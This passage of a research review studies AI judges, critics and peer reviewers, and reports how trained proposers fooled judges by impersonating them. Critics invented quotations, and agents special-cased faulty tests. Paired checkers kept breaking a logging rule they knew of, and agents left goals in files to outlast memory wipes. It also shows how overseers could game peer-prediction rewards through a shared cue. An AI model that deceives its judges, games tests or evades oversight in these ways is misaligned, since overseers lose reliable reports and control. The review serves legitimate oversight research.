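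The larger problem is that training made the answers more convincing to every judge. Zhou argues that a judge without the correct answer can only score how plausible an answer looks. If a wrong answer looks right to all the judges, it will pass any rule that only counts their votes, even one that requires unanimity.

Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. It also raised the share accepted by a larger judge that was not on the panel, from 56% to 85%.

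### Making the judge answer first

The judge could have caught most of these mistakes. When the same model solved the problems without seeing a proposed answer, it got 93% of them right. But when Zhou showed it proposed answers and told it to recompute each solution and reject any answer it was unsure of, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones.

Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. The judge's false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, even though it could see the proposed answer throughout. Both figures come from a subset of 128 test questions. On the full test set, hiding the proposed answer until the judge had solved the problem gave a similar false acceptance rate, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

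A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The actual rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so the instruction to recompute evidently didn't make the judge work independently.

Zhou also used the independent judge's verdict as the training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, before or after training. The proposer did not learn to deceive the judge, but its accuracy at maths hardly changed.

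The commit-first rule works only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou's judge was right 93% of the time and the proposer only 20%, an easier case than overseeing a proposer more capable than the judge. In a separate test, a judge selected programs from 16 candidates per problem. Answering first narrowed the gap between acceptance and true success from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but widened it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own programs were mostly wrong. The rule also needs answers that are easy to compare, but two correct programs can look very different.

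### Was the judge colluding or fooled?

Zhou's experiment used the same model as proposer and judge, so training could have made the judge more lenient. To check this, Zhou gave the trained model's wrong answers to a copy of the judge from before training. This copy's false acceptance rate also rose, from 65% to 89%, so the new answers were enough to fool it. Two other results also suggest that the judge was fooled. The judges from other model families accepted the wrong answers too, and the original judge rejected almost all of them once it had worked out its own answers.

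*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) provides a cleaner test because the judges were separate models that received no reward and never changed. Wang trained models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths, in 12 proposer-judge combinations. Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. In the worst case, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

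Many of the accepted answers were ordinary solutions with one mistake. In one example, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The proposer worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted it.

Larger judges were harder to fool. Late in the smaller proposer's training, judges from one model family with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of its wrong answers. But the judge only partly explains the lack of progress, because rewarding correct answers raised the larger proposer's accuracy by 5.4 points without detectably improving the smaller one's.

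A reward for agreement would create an incentive for these mistakes, and the commit-first rule might stop working. If the judge can see the proposed answer, training could teach it to copy that answer and present it as its own. Hiding the proposed answer would prevent copying, but both agents could still learn to give the same answer to every question, like the models that always answered 0 after majority-vote training.

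### Adding a critic with opposed rewards

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an opposing critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts supply the training reward. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a less capable model whose weights never changed.

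The proposer solved a competition-style maths problem, and the critic read the solution and wrote a critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. The researchers used ground truth only to measure the results.

At its peak, the proposer solved 74.7% of the held-out problems with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on ground truth reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on ground truth. The evidence that the critic raised the peak is limited, because it comes from four runs with a critic, three without and one with ground truth. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several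 answers to the same question as independent.

The critic helped more after the proposer's accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate. With a critic, the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained about as accurate for much longer. This matters most if the developer has no ground truth for deciding when to stop training.

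Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and was doing so in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer that faced a critic didn't develop these tricks, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

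It is less clear whether the critic has to be trained against the proposer. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, using a critic that didn't learn during training worked no better than using none. But Gould and colleagues (2026), whom Kenton and colleagues cite, imitated training by picking the best of several responses, and found that adding a critic improved accuracy while optimising the critic added little.

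A critic also has to know something the judge doesn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied critics without training them in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports improvements on code and logic problems for several pairings of a strong critic with a weaker judge. The critic didn't help when the judge merely summarised its arguments, or when the judge was already as good as the critic at telling right answers from wrong ones.

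### How the critic learned to mislead the judge

Kenton and colleagues gave the critic a higher reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. In most runs, they also instructed the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. Critics with more adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way, so the reward had overridden the instructions.

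In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every exchange. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, report that accuracy then collapsed. This would be expected if the judge always sided with the critic, because every solution would then earn a reward of 0.

Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented the collapse, but the critic still used bold text and capital letters and called errors catastrophic or irrefutable. The limit could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle fault that needs more than 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

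The critic became less honest when the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to under 50 words. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. Letting the proposer reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy nearly back to the stronger judge's level, although the proposer also used capital letters and accusations.

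A critic that is better at finding faults may not solve this problem. In another experiment, the researchers trained the critic using ground truth. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when they rewarded it directly for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

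According to Kenton and colleagues, concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026) with a similar setup found that the critic increasingly exploited the judge during training. The critic learned to win with spurious critiques, although the proposer's accuracy still rose. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems before training and had little room to reason. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

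The proposer's accuracy can rise even while the judge gets worse, because training depends on how a solution scores relative to others. If the judge rejects most correct solutions but rejects wrong ones even more often, the proposer still benefits from being right. This may be enough for Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who plan to keep only the trained proposer and discard the critic. It is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to keep the critic as a code reviewer, because a critic that objects to nearly everything gives little information about which changes contain bugs.

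### Letting an outside check settle each objection

Bluffing is no longer rewarded if something other than the judge's opinion decides whether an objection is valid. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic names one specific fault it expects in the proposer's work, and an external check tests that claim. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the proposer 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. For code, the critic proposes a test case, and running the program on it shows whether the critic is right.

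For biographies, the critic picked out a claim likely to be false, and a tool checked that claim against Wikipedia. After training, 88.9% of the facts stated in an 8-billion-parameter model's eight-sentence biographies were correct. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed almost six times as many checks.

Like Tirole's supervisor, this critic can't invent evidence. But the arrangement works only where a specific claim is easy to verify. No test can show whether a design will be hard to maintain, for example. On questions like that, the judge still has to weigh the critic's arguments, and the critic can still gain by exaggerating.

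### What if the critic stops trying to win?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that even in theory, a debate produces accurate verdicts only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Models that are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They therefore propose starting with models that don't collude and training them in a way that "locally precludes collusion".

Giving the critic and proposer opposed rewards protects the judge because a critic that stays silent about a fault loses what the proposer gains, so training would push it back towards reporting the fault. This protection only works if the critic learns from the loss. Two models that no longer learn, or that have goals beyond the reward, could still cooperate to mislead the judge.

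Kenton and colleagues tested models that don't initially try to win honestly. They instructed the proposer to give wrong answers and, in some runs with the weakened judge, instructed the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack right ones. Training still brought accuracy to about the usual peak, and the proposer came to ignore its instructions. The critic kept inventing errors, which made the judge less accurate. This was a mild test, because a model that had learned to collude during earlier training might be harder to correct than one that was only instructed to mislead.

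Even a small reward for agreement could undo this protection. Suppose the developer gives the critic a bonus of 0.3 whenever it endorses a solution and the judge accepts it. If objecting to a subtle bug would win only two of eight votes, the critic expects 0.25 from objecting and 0.3 from endorsing the solution. It would still object to an obvious bug if doing so would win seven votes, because it then expects 0.875. The critic would stop objecting first to the bugs that are hardest to explain.

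The same bonus would also discourage some bluffs. If an unfounded objection wins only one vote in eight, the critic gets a higher reward for endorsing the correct solution. But the critic's reward depends only on its chance of persuading the judge, so the bonus can't discourage weak bluffs without also discouraging true objections that the judge finds hard to follow.

### The missing direct test

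No published experiment appears to train a proposer, a critic and a judge together on a shared reward for consensus. A few come close.

Chen and colleagues trained a model as question-writer, solver and judge for more than 250 steps without a collapse, rewarding the judge only for formatting. The model averaged 59.9 across 22 benchmarks when all three roles were trained and 57.2 when the judge role was not. This is encouraging, but the benchmarks measured how well the model answered questions, not how often its judge accepted wrong answers, so they can't show whether the judge became more lenient.

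In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) also trained three roles, with a separate model as the judge. To avoid training the judge on its own scores, they gave it pairs of answers and assumed which was better from how each was produced. For example, they preferred the solver's answer to one by the question-writer, which had not been trained to answer questions. They also preferred an answer that combined solutions to smaller parts of the task over one written in a single attempt.

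These labels were often wrong. An independent model agreed with the first kind in 88% of comparisons at the start and about 66% later. Its agreement with the second kind rose from 21% to between 70% and 80%. Even so, the system with a trained judge outscored one with a fixed judge by 1.7 points on tasks with checkable answers and by 4.4 points on open-ended tasks. It also kept improving for ten rounds, while the version with a fixed judge stopped after about three. This judge was not rewarded for approving, so training the judge alongside the proposer is not harmful in itself, and the outcome depends on what the judge is trained to do.

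A Stanford student project used a shared reward but kept the judge fixed. In *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park had three language models solve coding problems together in a group chat. The reward came from a weaker model, the monitor, which read the chat and the code and gave a score between 0 and 1. Park then ran real tests on 50 held-out problems to see how much of the code worked. Each row in the table averages five runs.

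| How each agent earned its reward | Monitor's score | Share of code that passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Three agents, each given the full team score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Three agents, each graded separately by the monitor | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Three agents, each credited for its own effect on the team score | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

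Park estimated an agent's own effect by resampling only that agent's contribution and measuring how the team score changed. This kept the monitor's score close to the true result. Sharing the reward can't be the whole problem, because separate grades produced the same inflation. The difference between one agent and three with a shared score is also within the variation between runs.

Park's agents showed little sign of colluding. The monitor praised teamwork and clear explanations in code that failed every test, which again suggests that the judge was fooled. Park's remedy also wouldn't fix the problem with rewarding agreement, because an overseer that checks honestly lowers the shared reward when its partner approves everything.

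Kenton and colleagues' setup could provide the missing test if researchers rewarded the critic with r instead of 1 − r and trained the judge with a reward for matching the critic's recommendation. They could then compare how often the judge accepted planted faults before and after training. Because the reward overrode the instruction to be an honest broker, the critic would probably learn to endorse wrong solutions even if its prompt told it to look for faults. It is harder to predict how quickly the judge would start agreeing, since it could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own and would at first disagree with many of those endorsements.

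## Do agents that check each other's work stop enforcing the rules?

An overseer can change its behaviour without further training, because a language model with fixed weights still reads the record of earlier work, verdicts and rewards, and may adapt to it. Agents often build up such records together. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, counted 248,641 AI-written pull requests that an AI tool had reviewed, and in most cases the same product had written and reviewed the code.

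Two experiments from late 2026 put models in situations where breaking a rule is advantageous and the violation is visible in the record. Neither trained the models on a shared reward, so the experiments are evidence about habits that form during use.

### A rule that nobody could follow

One is Cahyono's experiment, introduced earlier, in which two agents check each other's work. In each episode, each agent tests a Python function against its specification and records whether the function has a bug. The agents then send each other two messages of up to 200 characters, and each accepts or rejects the other's conclusion. The rule requires complete logs, which ran from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and were too long for these messages, so an agent could comply only by rejecting.

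Each agent earned 10 points if its own verdict was right and another 10 if its partner's was right, so both always earned the same amount. This shared reward rewarded accuracy rather than agreement. If both agents had done their tasks correctly, each earned 20 points when both accepted the other's work and nothing when both rejected it. An agent that followed the rule and rejected correct work also received a review stating that its verdict was wrong.

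Shi and colleagues designed this game and, by Cahyono's account, saw joint acceptance in 94% of runs across ten models. Cahyono wanted to know why joint acceptance continues once it starts. Cahyono had each pair play with the reward until both agents had accepted in two episodes, then saved the pair's complete history. A saved history can be resumed many times with one thing changed each time, so differences between the continuations come from that change or from chance, not from how the pair came to accept.

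The study has 1,325 runs and uses 45 histories, 15 from each of three models. Most continuations lasted four or five episodes. The table shows the share of those episodes in which both agents accepted.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stopped without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
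| The reward stopped and a notice said so | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unverified acceptance cost 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stopped and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pairs needed the reward to start accepting, but not to keep accepting. It is less clear which part of the reward mattered, because pairs that never earned points also never received a review of their verdicts. They may have kept rejecting because they were never told that rejecting was usually wrong.

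Whether joint acceptance continues after an explicit notice may also depend on the task. In a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna, agents answered questions by searching a database instead of checking code. Joint acceptance continued in 12 of 25 episodes when the reward ended without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when agents were told it had ended.

The penalty was weaker than it looks. An agent that accepts its partner's correct work gains 10 points and loses 10, so it does no better than if it had rejected the work. But the partner still gains 10 points from the correct verdict. When both agents' work is correct, each ends up with 10 points if both accept and 0 if both reject. Joint acceptance is better for the pair than joint rejection as long as more than three quarters of the work is correct. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these agents would ignore a penalty large enough to make joint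 acceptance a loss.

The message naming the violation had a larger effect than the lost points, at least on GPT-6-Luna, whose joint acceptance fell in all 15 histories. The other two models mostly kept accepting.

### Was the joint acceptance collusion?

There are good reasons not to call this collusion. The rule was impossible to satisfy, so an agent that followed it would have repeatedly rejected correct work. Accepting the work was usually the right answer, and agents earned points for right answers.

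The agents also didn't need to cooperate to reach this conclusion, because accepting correct work added 10 points whatever the partner did. The record would look the same whether they independently stopped following a pointless rule or conspired to ignore it.

However, the instructions told the agents to maximise their reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", and their private reasoning shows that they knew they weren't complying. In 9 of the 45 pairs, the agents agreed in their messages to break the rule. The agents also kept breaking it after the reward had ended, when they no longer gained anything by doing so. Cahyono regards it as a reasonable adaptation that the agents started joint acceptance, and sees the problem as their continuing it.

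Simple repetition doesn't explain the persistence. Cahyono cut some histories off before the first joint acceptance, when the agents had mostly been rejecting, and introduced a new rule that allowed verdicts based on summaries. In 88 of 90 cases, the agent's first verdict under the new rule was to accept. The new rule openly invited the change, so this control isn't an exact mirror image, but it does show that a run of identical verdicts isn't enough by itself to keep these models giving the same verdict.

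Further pilots with GPT-6-Luna suggest that the agents had relaxed one rule without forming an alliance. An auditor asked each agent whether it had received its partner's complete log, and the partner would lose 10 points if the agent truthfully said "no". The agents did not cover for their partners in any of 60 answers. In another test, the partner gave a wrong answer, admitted that two of its tests had failed, and asked the agent to accept the answer as a favour. The agents accepted 2 of 27 such answers.

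In the planted-fault test described earlier, the pairs also started enforcing the rule again as soon as they could. Once complete logs could get through, the three models accepted faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases, and agents with no memory of the game accepted none.

These results fit agents jointly relaxing a bad rule better than tacit collusion, in which agents benefit at the expense of those they serve. But they don't show that relaxing the rule was harmless. In the favour test the partner admitted its doubts, and in the repaired channel the judge could read everything, so neither test shows how often these agents would accept a confident 200-character summary that hid a fault. The rule about complete logs was meant to prevent agents from accepting such summaries.

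A developer could cause the same thing by accident. If a code reviewer must run a test suite that always times out, and the developer scores the reviewer on whether its verdicts are right, the reviewer has a reason to stop waiting for the tests. It might go on approving untested code after the scoring ends.

### Replacing one of the agents

When a pair of agents has stopped enforcing a rule, an obvious response is to split them up. Cahyono did this by erasing one agent's memory at the saved point, in effect replacing that agent with a newcomer.

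After the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so joint acceptance ended in every run. But the agent that stayed still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. GPT-6-Luna's rate was also 73% when the agent received a notice that its partner was new. A partner that followed the rule had some influence, since GPT-6-Luna (88% of verdicts) and Gemini (100%) had accepted unverified work more often with their old partners.

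This is further evidence that each agent was lenient out of its own habit, not because the pair had agreed to be lenient with each other. Such an agreement would give an agent little reason to be lenient with a stranger who rejects its work.

Joint acceptance returned while the reward was still in place. The table shows the number of runs in which both agents accepted in at least two of the five episodes after the change.

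| Model | One agent replaced | Both agents replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

The return may have been faster because the old agent already accepted, so the pair only had to wait for the newcomer to learn this from its own rewards. That could happen without any influence from the old agent. The newcomer accepted clearly more often than agents in all-new pairs only for Gemini, at 49% compared with 22%.

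Using a different model as the newcomer didn't prevent the return either. It happened in 69 of 90 mixed runs, and how quickly it happened depended mostly on how readily the new model accepted. DeepSeek newcomers joined in soonest.

Q-learning sellers behave very differently. The stranger test on sellers showed that their high prices mostly collapse when a seller is paired with one from another training run. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, attribute this to each policy overfitting to the one rival it trained against.

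Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the overfitting to the decline in exploration during training. The sellers end up visiting only a few combinations of prices, so most entries in their tables keep their starting values or are based on only a handful of trials. A seller facing an unfamiliar rival soon has to rely on those entries. With more prices to choose from, the same amount of training covers even less of the table, and the price index of pairs that trained together fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200.

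A language model has no such gaps. The agents in Cahyono's game had, in effect, learned to accept a good summary as enough evidence, and they could do this no matter who wrote it.

The kind of learner may not be the whole explanation, however. A seller profits from a high price only if its rival also charges one, while an agent in the checking game gains from accepting correct work whatever its partner does. Coordination should therefore be more fragile among sellers, even if all the agents are language models. Cahyono ran a small pilot in which pairs of GPT-6-Luna sellers had settled on collusive prices in three markets. The sellers kept to those prices in all 30 of the following rounds when both stayed, but in only 9 of 30 when a new seller replaced one of them. New sellers tended to start above the monopoly price, so the change was not a return to competition.

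Overseers rewarded for agreeing fall somewhere between these cases. Like sellers, they need their partner to act the same way, but any newcomer can easily adopt the convention of approving everything. Rotating overseers would therefore accomplish little while the reward stays in place.

### How much memory the habit needs

Erasing both agents' entire memories ended joint acceptance in every history, but erasing only part of them usually didn't. Each agent's memory held its chats with its partner, the reasons it gave for its verdicts, and its private reflections. Cahyono removed one of these at a time from both agents when the reward stopped without notice.

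The effect of removing the chats, the reasons or the reflections depended on the model. DeepSeek pairs still jointly accepted in at least 99% of episodes whichever part was removed. Without the chats, joint acceptance stopped for GPT-6-Luna and fell to 45% for Gemini. Without the reasons, it fell to 26% for GPT-6-Luna and did not change for Gemini. Without the reflections, it was 66% for GPT-6-Luna and 90% for Gemini. A developer who erased only one part could therefore leave joint acceptance intact.

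After their chats were removed, Gemini pairs that had openly agreed to accept each other's work kept doing so in 22 of 23 episodes, compared with only 11 of 50 for pairs that had begun accepting it without an open agreement. Agents with an agreement may restate it in the reasons they give, which would preserve it after the original messages are gone.

GPT-6-Luna's habit also depended on remembering the reward. For five of the histories, Cahyono limited the agents' memory to their most recent episodes. Agents that remembered the last two episodes immediately stopped accepting jointly, although those episodes included a joint acceptance. Agents that remembered the last five continued for a few episodes, then stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. With full memory, the pairs still accepted jointly in 72% of episodes up to ten episodes after the reward ended. Unrewarded acceptances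 alone were evidently not enough to sustain the habit.

Clearing an agent's memory also works only if nothing else carries over between sessions. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) removed the memory tool from agents they had instructed or prompted to be misaligned. The agents left their goals in files instead, and later agents acted on those goals in 11% of runs.

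### When a teammate's cheat passes the check

Failure to enforce a rule can also spread to agents that had no part in the original failure. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming task in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code that special-cases the tests, but allowed agents to stop and report the problem instead.

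Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code. A program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, so the program in effect approved cheating and rejected honest work.

Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. In live teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison exaggerates the effect if some problems are easier to cheat on, because cheats would then cluster in certain teams even if teammates didn't influence each other. Vaid therefore also set the number of accepted cheats in the record directly. Raising it from none to one increased the cheating rate of the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from 44% to 96%. GPT-4.1 went from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra started at 17% and reached 58%.

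The 44% is probably due to a sentence in the team instructions, which gave the rule that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With that sentence and no example in view, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat that the record labelled "rejected". Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats also cheated.

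Agents seem to treat an "accepted" label on a cheat as permission, and they often mentioned this in their reasoning. The cheat's code also seems to show them a method that works, even if the cheat was rejected. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no named source raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Keeping rejected work out of the shared record might therefore help, but Vaid did not test this.

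As in the checking game, agents were more likely to cheat when they could still see the record of an earlier cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller. It cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

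Cheating could also spread through larger groups without any labels. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But this happened on only one of the two problems. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Honest teammates could slow the cheating if they spoke up early. When one warned the team chat about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% did if the record labelled it "accepted". If overseers behave the same way, a critic's objection might have little effect once the judge has approved the work.

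### When agents keep to the rule

These effects vary greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 of Vaid's cases and reported the faulty test every time.

A second randomised experiment found a much smaller average effect. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, placed 1,260 agents from seven models in teams with a scripted teammate. If the teammate said nothing, 62.9% of agents cheated on a similar impossible task. If it said it had cheated and that "everyone does it", 66.2% did. If it said it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, 55.7% did.

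The teammate's effect varied by model, which the averages don't show. Two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, usually before the teammate had said anything. DeepSeek V4 Pro's cheating rate was 78.3% with a silent teammate, 98.3% with a cheating one and 45.0% with an honest one. After reading a single message, some of its agents described cheating as the team's established practice.

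The design also gave the teammate less influence than Vaid's experiments did. Every agent had a different task, so it had no code to copy, and no label showed that the system had accepted the cheat. Together, the two studies suggest that hearing about a violation influences agents less than seeing it pass the check.

Models can also resist direct pressure. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine models estimate account balances for a human auditor. In each case, documents supported half of the client's explanation for a low figure, so the correct estimate was midway between the client's figure and the audit team's. A senior partner, a colleague or the client's finance chief then disputed the estimate without new evidence.

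No model yielded significantly when the client wanted a lower figure, and only two yielded when the partner wanted one. When the client also hinted at a job for the auditor, nearly all the models referred the matter to someone more senior. The prompt didn't quote the auditing standards, so the models relied on what they had learned about them in training.

The audit task is closer to an overseer's position than a coding contest is, because the client, like a proposer, wants its work approved. But unlike in Cahyono's game, the models could follow the standard and had no history of earning points by ignoring it. A single unsupported request is also a much weaker influence than a long series of rewarded approvals, so an overseer could pass Wang's test on its first day and still stop enforcing a rule after months of work with the same proposer.

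## Can payment rules reward agreement only when it is informative?

Many of the failures described so far begin with a reward that overseers can earn without examining the work. A developer who lacks ground truth can still try to design a better reward. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules, developed by economists for tasks such as product reviews and peer grading, that reward each participant based on how its reports relate to other participants' reports, without checking them against the truth. The simplest version is the agreement reward described earlier, under which blanket approval earns the most. More elaborate rules try to reward only agreement that overseers couldn't have reached without examining the work.

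### Scoring a report as a forecast

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A buyer has a good experience with probability 0.85 if the quality is high and 0.45 if it is low. A buyer who has a bad experience should still think the next buyer has a 0.54 probability of a good one. So if a website pays buyers for matching each other, this buyer will report a good experience.

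Miller and colleagues' method turns each buyer's report into a forecast of another buyer's report. The website, which has to know these probabilities, converts "bad" into a 54% chance that the other buyer reports "good", and "good" into a 71% chance. The buyer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report, so scores are negative and those closer to zero are better. If the other buyer is honest, a buyer who had a bad experience expects a score of −0.69 from reporting it and −0.75 from claiming a good one, so honesty has the better expected score.

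But if all buyers always report "good", each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, every time, which is better than the −0.63 that honest buyers average. No buyer gains by switching to "bad" on their own either, because that would score −0.62.

People can coordinate on uninformative reports without discussing them. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) had groups of three or four online workers play a reporting game for 20 or 30 rounds. The players couldn't communicate, but they saw a summary of earlier reports. One payment rule gave each player $1.20 or $1.50 if everyone made the same report, and an average of $0.91 if everyone was honest. Under rules like this, most players settled on uninformative reports.

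The researchers also tried a rule that paid $0.15 for unanimous reports and an average of $0.50 for honest ones. Players stopped coordinating on a single report, but they didn't become honest. Without peer prediction, most players were consistently truthful, so the payments had made the reports less truthful.

### Comparing verdicts across many tasks

Later rules compare reports on several similar tasks, so the developer doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, known as correlated agreement, pays an overseer 1 for matching its partner on the same task and deducts 1 if its verdict matches the partner's verdict on a different task. Two overseers that approve everything match in both comparisons and earn 0. If half the work is faulty and each overseer is right 80% of the time, honest overseers match on 68% of shared tasks and 50% of unrelated ones, so each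 earns 0.18 on average.

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, uses the determinant of the table of joint verdicts instead. For the same two honest overseers, the probabilities are:

| | Partner approves | Partner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer approves | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Overseer rejects | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The determinant is the product of the two agreement cells minus the product of the two disagreement cells, or 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. If both overseers approve everything, the top left cell is 1 and the others are 0, so the determinant is 0. It is also 0 if they flip coins independently.

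The developer can't see these probabilities, so the rule divides the tasks into two batches, counts the joint verdicts in each, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables of counts. Chance patterns in separate batches cancel on average, so the expected payment is proportional to the square of the true determinant. Squaring the determinant of a single batch would reward chance patterns, because a square is never negative.

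Kong proves that this rule is "dominantly truthful" with as few as four tasks when there are two possible verdicts. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) defines this to mean that honest reporting earns the highest expected payment whatever the others do, and strictly more than uninformative reporting if the others are honest. The second condition rules out a flat fee, which pays the same for any report. Paying according to Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, would also reward informative reports. But *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) notes that no rule can pay exactly that amount on average with a fixed, finite number of tasks.

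The theorem holds with four tasks, but the reward is then very noisy. In the example, two honest overseers receive a payment of 0 about 92% of the time, +1 about 6% of the time and −1 about 2% of the time. A training algorithm would need many four-task batches to learn that honesty is rewarded.

The rule also pays overseers that reverse every verdict the same as honest ones, because the table has the same determinant in both cases. If an overseer misreports a share e of its findings, its expected payment is (1 − 2e)² times the honest payment. This is 64% at e = 0.1, 0 at e = 0.5, and 64% again at e = 0.9. Training would therefore push an overseer that starts mostly honest towards honesty, and one that starts mostly dishonest towards reversing every verdict.

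### When both overseers follow the same cue

Suppose half of all code changes contain comments, and comments are unrelated to bugs. If both overseers approve exactly the changes with comments, they always agree and use each verdict half the time. The determinant is then 0.5² = 0.25, the highest possible value.

| Determinant | Partner checks honestly | Partner follows the cue | Partner approves everything |
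|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer checks honestly | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Overseer follows the cue | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Overseer approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the payment depends on the square of the determinant, following the cue together pays 7.7 times as much as checking honestly together. If only 10% of changes are faulty, rejecting half of all changes might look suspicious, but the overseers could use a cue that picks out 10% of changes instead. The determinant would then be 0.09 for following the cue and 0.0324 for honest checking, so the cue would still pay 7.7 times as much. The ratio falls to about 1.5 if the overseers are 95% accurate.

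The last column also shows that blanket approval remains an equilibrium. If one overseer approves everything, the other earns nothing whatever it does, so it has no incentive to start checking. This reward would therefore not help a pair that already approves everything.

The cue violates an assumption of Kong's theorem, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. Kong assumes that an overseer's only information about its partner's report comes from its own honest judgement of the task. Overseers that can see the same comments also get information about each other's reports from those comments, even when separated so they can't communicate.

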